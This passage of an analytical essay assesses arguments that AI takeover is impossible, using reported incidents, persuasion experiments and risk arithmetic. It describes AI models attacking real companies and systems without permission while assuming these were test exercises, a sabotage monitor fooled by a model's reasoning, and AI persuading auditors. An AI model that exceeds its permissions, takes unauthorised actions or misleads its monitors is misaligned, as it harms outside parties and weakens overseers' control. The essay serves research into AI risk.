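Opus 4.7 fits less well. It wrote that the company was real and attacked it anyway, assuming that anything it could reach must be part of the exercise. In replays, the model interacted with the site about two-thirds of the time, whether or not it was given stronger evidence that the company was real. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining interactions involved only reading. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The model lacked judgment in the ordinary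 sense, because it failed to ask whether it had permission, but it had not confused the world with a representation of it.

People also explain away evidence that would interrupt a plan. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* did so until their ship ran aground, and nobody concludes that they were incapable of judgment. The incidents therefore cannot show that computers lack it in principle. Newer models are also better in this respect. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of its runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that the environment was fake, so the figures may exaggerate how often they would do so in the real world.

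Smith could reply that better training produces better reckoning, and that the newer models still do not care whether the people they might harm exist. He may be right, but the calculation with *H* is also reckoning, and a system that carried it out reliably would have stopped without caring about anyone. Safety depends on how reliably a system stops, and current systems do not stop reliably enough.

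Whichever account of judgment is right, lacking it did not make these models harmless. A less capable model with the same faults could not have published the package or entered the database, while an equally capable model with better judgment would have stopped early on. An argument that machines will always lack judgment therefore does not show that they are safe, unless they also lack the ability to do harm.

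Restraint does not improve with capability, either. In the same simulated exercise, the older and weaker Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21 per cent of runs, about a quarter of the rate for Mythos 5. In July, Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately, because the research model was the only one that stopped. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so its restraint was largely luck.

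Landgrebe and Smith can fairly point out that bad judgment would also make a system worse at plotting a takeover. A system that mistakes the real internet for a simulation will waste effort, hit the wrong targets and neglect to cover its tracks. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents, and PyPI removed the package quickly. A machine that set out to take power would need a better grasp of what was real, which is some reassurance about deliberate takeover but not about accidents.

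Bad reasoning can also defeat oversight without any intention to deceive. Anthropic ran the transcripts through an AI monitor designed mainly to detect sabotage. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When staff showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. Other monitors, which Anthropic had built to block such behaviour, caught it reliably.

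### Human error and limited harm

One can object that people caused these incidents by connecting the test machines to the internet and writing false instructions. A person told that everything on a training ground is fake may also break a real window. Anthropic accepts that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, draws the same lesson from them as from the Hugging Face case, which he had described as more about containment than about an attacker.

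This explains how the models reached the internet, but not everything they did there. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real, and Mythos 5 carried on in replays that gave it much better evidence of this. In two other cases, the connection was not accidental. The OpenAI models had no open path to the internet and made their own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

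People will also go on making such mistakes. The fault in Anthropic's tests went unnoticed for months, even though the company specialises in AI safety. A system that is safe only when nobody misconfigures anything depends on a condition that large organisations rarely meet. A human security tester who found a way out of the exercise would normally stop and phone someone, which protects outsiders when the test has been set up wrongly. Smith had this sort of judgment in mind when he warned against giving a reckoning system work that calls for it.

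A model may behave better if it has a way to stop. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an explicit option to end a broken task without penalty, the model took that option every time, within four turns of losing its target. Developers can therefore supply some of the missing caution without settling what judgment is. But they have to anticipate the situation, and Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed real and simulated signs and had no permitted solution.

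The second part of the objection, that the damage fell far short of a catastrophe, is clearly right. Anthropic described the most serious impact it had found by July as access to several hundred rows of a company's data. It thinks all 15 systems that installed the malicious package belonged to security companies checking new software. Each incident involved a single copy of a model trying to finish its exercise, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond that. Mythos 5 did look for money, but only to pay for a phone number it needed for an account. This is a small example of a harmless goal giving a system a reason to acquire resources, whether or not one calls that a will, but it is very far from a plan to gain power over people.

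The harm a similar accident could do depends on what the model can break into. In the three incidents disclosed in July, the Claude models used basic methods against weak security. GPT-6.2 Astra can defeat much stronger security, at least when nobody is defending the network, so a model with that ability and Mythos 5's recklessness could reach far more important systems. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their defences. However, a system would also have to deal with people who could disconnect machines, restore backups and fight back before it could turn such a break-in into lasting control over human affairs. A test on a network without users cannot measure whether the system could win those people over.

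## Experiments on persuasion by chatbots

Carlsmith lists persuasion among the abilities that bring real power. Landgrebe and Smith think machines will never be good at it because, as Rapaport quotes them, they hold that machines cannot attain "mastery of language", which they consider both necessary and sufficient for AGI. People understand each other because they share background knowledge and interpret each remark in light of their intentions at that moment.

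Besides their general argument about complex systems, Landgrebe and Smith argue that the possible conversations soon outnumber the stars in the galaxy. If every turn allowed 1,000 sensible things to say, for example, four turns could go in a trillion ways, and no training data could cover them all. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that chatbots can react to what users type but cannot sustain a conversation that meets people's more demanding psychological needs.

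The claim that machines cannot truly converse directly supports the conclusion that AI cannot take over, because a machine that cannot truly converse could hardly win over voters, officials or the engineers who guard it.

The argument from numbers is weak because people also take part in conversations unlike any they have heard before. Rapaport asks why an AI would need perfect language when imperfect conversation might be enough to act in the world. Influencing people may require even less, since a poster can change someone's mind without conversing at all. The question is then how much a chatbot can influence people without mastering language.

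### Chatbots against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in Britain, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their persuader was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further each group of human persuaders moved opinion than the control conversation did.

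| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point afterwards, which may have been chance.

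The AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

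Landgrebe and Smith could cite this in their favour, because producing many claims is not the same as mastering language. But even the slowed-down AI did as well as some of the best debaters in the world, so any deeper understanding the debaters had gave them no advantage here. A follower of Dreyfus might object that debaters rely too much on facts and that real persuasion depends on sensitivity to the other person. In most of the human conversations, though, the persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or careful listening, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

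The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, though a pleasant ten-minute conversation with a stranger is a weak test of whether AI can meet psychological needs.

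### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. A median of ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

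Earlier studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent remained after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested a chatbot arguing in favour of immigration, found that 57 per cent remained after five weeks. These studies used different models and topics, so the figures are not directly comparable, but all of them show substantial fading. Anyone who wanted lasting influence would probably have to keep talking to people, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

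### Eight weeks of covert argument

One common fear is that a chatbot could use repeated everyday conversations to change people's views without their noticing. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

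The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The small covert effect is consistent with the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured how persuasive an AI is once someone has agreed to discuss a subject with it. Velez and colleagues measured how much influence a chatbot gains from everyday use, which also depends on how often the subject comes up. Most people probably rarely discuss a particular economic policy with a chatbot. The open conversation also took place after the eight weeks of ordinary use, so the 21 points probably describe a fresh effect that would fade.

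This is good evidence against the fear of unnoticed mass manipulation, at least for one policy over two months. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Even so, one percentage point of 50 million voters would be 500,000 people, enough to decide a close referendum. A chatbot that kept steering conversations towards politics would have more opportunities to persuade, but its users would also be more likely to notice.

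### Getting people to listen

Political campaigns have met the same obstacle. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections and found very few. One campaign that used chatbots to send text messages reported that only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, about as much as in the experiments, average opinion among all the targeted voters would have moved by only 0.2 points.

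Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because an advertisement is not a conversation and many other things affect an election.

Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, likewise argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, each persuaded voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional methods. That saving would help a campaign, but persuading an electorate would still be expensive.

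Political control also requires much more than changing opinions. Someone who comes to support a different policy still has a vote, can change their mind again and will hear from the other side, which may have its own chatbots. A government depends on officials, courts and police, and none of these experiments tested whether an AI could win their loyalty and keep it for years.

However, an AI system might need to persuade only an administrator to grant it access or an auditor to approve its work, rather than millions of people. Inattention would not protect these people, because reading what the AI writes is part of their job. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit it, but their experiments are only indirect evidence of this danger. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 costs very little, whereas an engineer who hands over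 a password may lose their job, and can ask a colleague first.

So a chatbot can influence people without the mastery of language that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind. They can still argue that winning power would take years of building trust and negotiating, often face to face, and that short text conversations between strangers are weak evidence of whether a chatbot could do this.

### Whether it helps to know that it is a machine

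Jana Sedlakova raises a different worry about conversation in an essay on chatbots in psychotherapy. She agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that a chatbot cannot commit itself to what it says or take responsibility for it as a person can. But a patient may still form a relationship with it and treat it as an authority. People who at first find such conversations limited may change how they talk until the machine's way of talking seems natural. The machine would then become part of human conversation without gaining any human ability. Fjelland similarly thinks people can come to depend on machines that understand nothing.

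Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that an intelligent person may well talk to a chatbot but will know that it is a machine. They argued that such a person can only trick herself, for the moment, into having what looks like a conversation. This may be true of most users, but it is reassuring only if people are harder to influence when they know they are talking to a machine.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this almost directly in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and the third saw the same notice together with the chatbot's instructions. The instructions told the chatbot which position to argue for and how, and to hide its aim of persuading people.

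Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI notice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In all three groups, 98 to 99 per cent of participants said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. Landgrebe and Smith expect intelligent users to know this, but the chatbot still changed the participants' views.

Labelling written messages as AI-generated makes little difference to their persuasiveness either. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that AI-written messages about policies moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human author or was missing. Nearly 95 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it. Some older studies had different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey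 of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written, though people can still be influenced by an argument they rate poorly.

People may even resist an argument less when they know it comes from a machine. In the experiments that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, all participants talked to an AI, but some believed it was a person. The conversations were about matters of taste, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI cannot really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed, so there seemed little point in arguing with it. Landgrebe and Smith also think that machines have no opinions, and here that belief seems to have made people easier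 to persuade. The effect may not extend to more serious subjects, though, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research in which a conversation partner seemed equally persuasive whether people took it for a human or an AI.

One reason labels have so little effect may be that people respond more to the information than to the speaker. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of a chatbot that discussed conspiracy theories with believers. A version that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points, and the researchers could not detect any difference between it and the standard persuasive version. A version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did much worse. People learn from an encyclopedia without thinking that it understands them, and a chatbot may influence them in a similar way.

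Knowing the chatbot's purpose did give people some protection in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Among participants who saw its instructions, support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups, and they reported arguing against it more in their minds. But disclosure works only if it is true. A campaign can lie about its chatbot's purpose, and developers cannot disclose an aim they do not know their system has.

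## How much an impossibility argument should lower the estimated risk

Even a reader who has weighed the objections to Landgrebe and Smith and still finds their argument convincing cannot put the chance of an AI takeover at zero. Convincing arguments sometimes contain mistakes, and the reader has to allow for the chance that this one does.

### The chance of a hidden flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to make this allowance for disasters that experts consider very unlikely. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

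P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

In one of their examples, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Those probabilities multiply to one in a million, so the real risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate. A claim that something is impossible is the extreme case, because it sets P(X given A) to zero but leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

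Ord and colleagues' test case was particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster was below 10<sup>-40</sup>. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far greater.

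Such mistakes do happen. One statistical estimate suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. An American collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in its safety case. The case relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can therefore have a true conclusion, so P(X given not-A) has to account for the possibility that machines are harmless for some other reason.

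### Ninety per cent confidence

Suppose the reader is 90 per cent confident in the impossibility argument, sees no risk if it is sound, and puts the risk at 5 per cent if it is not. The estimated risk is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent. The argument has cut the estimate to a tenth, but 1 in 200 is still a high chance of permanent disaster. To lower the estimate to one in a million, the reader would have to be 99.998 per cent confident in the argument.

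Even 90 per cent is high for a disputed philosophical argument. Rapaport's reconstruction of the book has four premises, and the last step needs a fifth, that only an AGI could rule the world. If the reader is 97 per cent sure of each premise and the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is 86 per cent. The remaining risk is then 0.7 per cent.

A second argument for the same conclusion can lower the estimated risk further. If the reader is also 90 per cent confident in the argument that machines cannot have a will, and the two arguments fail independently, both fail only 1 time in 100, and the risk falls to 0.05 per cent. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of black holes for using this method. It argued that such black holes would evaporate, that they would probably lose their electric charge only if they could also evaporate, and that any stable ones capable of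 quickly destroying the Earth would already have destroyed certain stars. But Landgrebe and Smith's two arguments are not independent. Their first reason for denying machines a will is that nobody can model the will mathematically, so if they are wrong about the need for a mathematical model, both arguments fail.

The reader's confidence should also change with the evidence. Suppose a machine does something that was twice as likely if the argument is unsound as if it is sound. The odds in the argument's favour then fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, which lowers the reader's confidence from 90 to 82 per cent and raises the risk to 0.9 per cent.

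### An argument about human-like machines only

These figures apply only if a sound argument would remove all the danger. An argument that covers only human-like AGI would still leave the risks from machines that are very capable in other ways, and from people who misuse them. The table compares the two cases, both with a 5 per cent risk if the argument is unsound. In the last column, a 1 per cent risk remains even if the argument is sound.

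| Confidence in the argument | Total risk if a sound argument removes all danger | Total risk if 1% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 1.04% |
| 99.9% | 0.005% | 1.004% |

In the last column, a reader who goes from 90 per cent confidence in the impossibility argument to certainty lowers the estimated risk only from 1.4 to 1 per cent. To lower it further, the reader needs evidence about what machines without human-like intelligence can do, such as the hacking tests and the persuasion experiments.

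The 1 per cent is only an illustration, but a survey gives some idea of what figure experts might use instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of AI experts for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median answer was 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10 per cent if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans. If we use 2 per cent for the risk if the impossibility argument is right and 10 per cent if it is wrong, then with 90 per cent confidence in the argument the total risk is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 per cent.

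This calculation probably overstates the risk. Slow progress until 2030 would not rule out AGI in 2060, so the 2 per cent includes some danger from human-like machines. A catastrophe on that scale would also not necessarily be existential. But the experts clearly thought some danger would remain even if AI stayed an assistant.

### Russell, Rutherford and Szilard

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell responds to experts who say that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible. He objects to a report by AI100, a long-term study of AI based at Stanford, which said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He compares this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Russell says the report gave no evidence, and he asks what evidence could show that no possible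 arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He concludes that people cannot insure themselves against a catastrophe by "betting against human ingenuity".

The complaint about missing evidence is fair to AI100 but not to Landgrebe and Smith, who later wrote a book of arguments. They also do not need to rule out every arrangement of atoms, because their claim is about machines, not living things. His remark about insurance does apply to them. People insure against events they do not expect, so someone who thinks AGI is probably impossible can still want protection in case it is possible.

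Russell's best-known example comes from nuclear physics, and he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe used it in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, 2016). On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, dismissed the prospect of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

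Rutherford had a good reason for his view. As the online magazine UnHerd explains, an experimenter had to fire so many protons to hit a single lithium nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released. Szilard thought of using neutrons instead. If each nucleus that a neutron struck released more neutrons, the reaction would keep itself going. Rutherford was right about his own method, but his argument didn't cover Szilard's. Rapaport criticizes Landgrebe and Smith in a similar way when he says they have shown only that no ladder reaches the moon.

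The story is less dramatic than it sounds, because the 24 hours separate a remark from an idea, and Szilard did not demonstrate the relevant reaction in uranium until 1939. It is also a single case, remembered because the expert was wrong. Physicists who said that perpetual motion was impossible have been right for centuries. The story therefore shows that a great scientist with a sound argument about one method can be wrong about the general conclusion, but not how often this happens.

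### Bengio's answer

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Yoshua Bengio replies to people who think AGI is impossible or centuries away. He says they often conflate several ideas. He is willing to grant that machines lack "true" intelligence, if that means human-like intelligence, but he calls the point a distraction because what matters is a system's capabilities and goals.

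This works well against people who say only that machines will never be conscious or that they only predict the next word, but less well against Landgrebe and Smith, who also deny that machines will ever perform as well as people across the board. Bengio writes that nobody can rule out AGI without relying on personal belief instead of science. This overlooks Landgrebe and Smith, who argue from mathematics and physics, whether or not their argument succeeds.

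He has a better reply to them elsewhere in the essay, where he argues that a dangerous AI need not have every human ability. It would only have to match the best people at AI research, because a company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies and use them to build something more capable. If he is right, an argument that machines will never look after children or silence a heckler still leaves considerable risk, as in the last column of the table.

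Bengio also admits that before ChatGPT, he and most other AI researchers expected such abilities to be decades away. He concludes that people should plan for both fast and slow progress. He thinks anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence, because the stakes are so high.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

One objection to this approach is that it could make almost any sacrifice seem worthwhile, however good the impossibility argument was. Suppose a reader is 99.9999 per cent confident in the argument and puts the risk at 5 per cent if it is unsound. The total risk is then 1 in 20 million. With eight billion lives at stake, that comes to 400 expected deaths, or 500 million if the reader also counts 10<sup>16</sup> people who might live in the future. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but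 threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems a reason to hand over one's wallet.

Bengio replies that the probabilities are not tiny, since the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction-level harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the same answer. This is a good reply for people who accept the 5 per cent figure, but someone convinced by Landgrebe and Smith does not. That reader's estimate of the risk depends on how confident they are in the impossibility argument. If they are 90 per cent confident, and the 5 per cent figure applies if the argument is wrong, the risk is 1 in 200. That would mean 40 million expected deaths among people alive today if the disaster killed everyone, which is serious even without counting future generations. At 99.9999 per cent confidence, the objection about tiny probabilities is strong, but hardly anyone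 could justify so much confidence in a disputed argument.

Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that their method might rule out dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out. But researchers have described in some detail how AI could cause a disaster. Their descriptions may be wrong, but they give a reason to think that building powerful AI is more dangerous than not building it.

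### Estimates without a method

A more damaging objection is that nobody knows what numbers to put into the formula. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters can justify a probability in only three ways, and that all three fail here. They can count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened. They can calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but there is no such theory of technological progress and politics. Or they can rely on their own judgement, but their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting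 other events, put it at 0.38 per cent.

A forecaster's good record is only weak evidence that their estimates for rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, with a standard scoring method, that the first is better. Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) reports that in an earlier survey by the same institute, asking the question differently changed the estimated chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

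The 5 per cent and the 90 per cent in the worked example are guesses of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on such a guess alone. But their objection also applies to anyone who says the risk is zero, because the lack of a justification for 5 per cent doesn't justify 0. One reader of their essay similarly commented that uncertainty about the risk also makes it hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

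Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that estimates of an AI catastrophe are best guesses based on little evidence, and recommends ways of handling uncertainty without probabilities. People who distrust the estimates can also use the formula by working backwards from the risk they would tolerate. Suppose a society would accept at most a million expected deaths from AI. With eight billion people, the chance of a disaster that kills everyone must then be at most 1 in 8,000. A reader who is 90 per cent confident in the impossibility argument would need to show that the risk is at most 1 in 800 if the argument is wrong. That is about a third of the median superforecaster's estimate, so the reader would need a further argument to support it.

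Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Better defences for computer networks are an obvious candidate, since ordinary criminals also attack networks. Someone who agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that AGI is impossible could still support that policy.

### What a proof would need

Landgrebe and Smith's defenders can also reply that a valid proof should not be averaged with uncertain forecasts. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, and no survey of mathematicians could make it even slightly probable that there is one. If somebody has proved that machines cannot take over, AI researchers' expectations are equally irrelevant.

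An impossibility proof would justify an estimate of zero risk only if three things were true. Its reasoning would have to contain no errors, which a proof assistant can check. Its premises would have to be true of actual brains and machines. And its conclusion would have to cover every ability that a disaster might require, since otherwise some risk would remain.

The premises are the hardest part of an impossibility argument, because mathematics alone cannot establish them. Ord and colleagues separate errors of calculation from errors in the model and errors in the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. He was wrong mainly because he didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed it. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield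 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction of one form of lithium.

Landgrebe and Smith's claim that emulation is the only way to build an intelligent machine is an empirical premise, and engineers could disprove it by finding another way. Their argument also lacks a derivation like Turing's, and it does not cover machines that are more capable than people without being more intelligent in their sense. So it can lower the estimated risk, but it cannot settle the matter as a proof would.

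### When experts expect AGI

Expert opinion gives some idea of how unusual it is to be 90 per cent confident in impossibility, though it is no substitute for an argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its panel from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

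Assuming that AGI arrives at all, the median expert's forecast was a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80 per cent, which is only roughly right for medians, gives a chance of AGI of about 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, with the other 40 per cent spread over later dates and "never". Members of the panel also disagree with one another. In an earlier survey, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, even people who broadly agreed about AI's effects gave deeply conflicting reasons for their forecasts.

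The median expert therefore gives a 20 per cent chance that the panel will not recognise AGI this century, for any reason. AGI might be impossible, but it might also be too expensive, arrive after 2100, or exist without most of the panel agreeing that it does. A reader who gives impossibility alone a 90 per cent chance disagrees sharply with the median expert. That reader may still be right, because the survey did not ask about Landgrebe and Smith's argument, and many of the experts may never have read it.

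The question is also about a future vote, which is different from whether AGI will exist. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised the project for blurring a similar distinction in an earlier report, and the institute corrected the wording. The dates may also be too late. In the same survey, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80 per cent chance of completing software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model while the survey was still open.

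Such a wide spread of dates is not a reason to wait. Bengio points out that laws and treaties can take years or decades to put in place. Russell asks whether people who discovered an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. The arrival of AGI is far harder to predict than an asteroid's path, but that uncertainty makes it harder to say how long preparations can safely wait.
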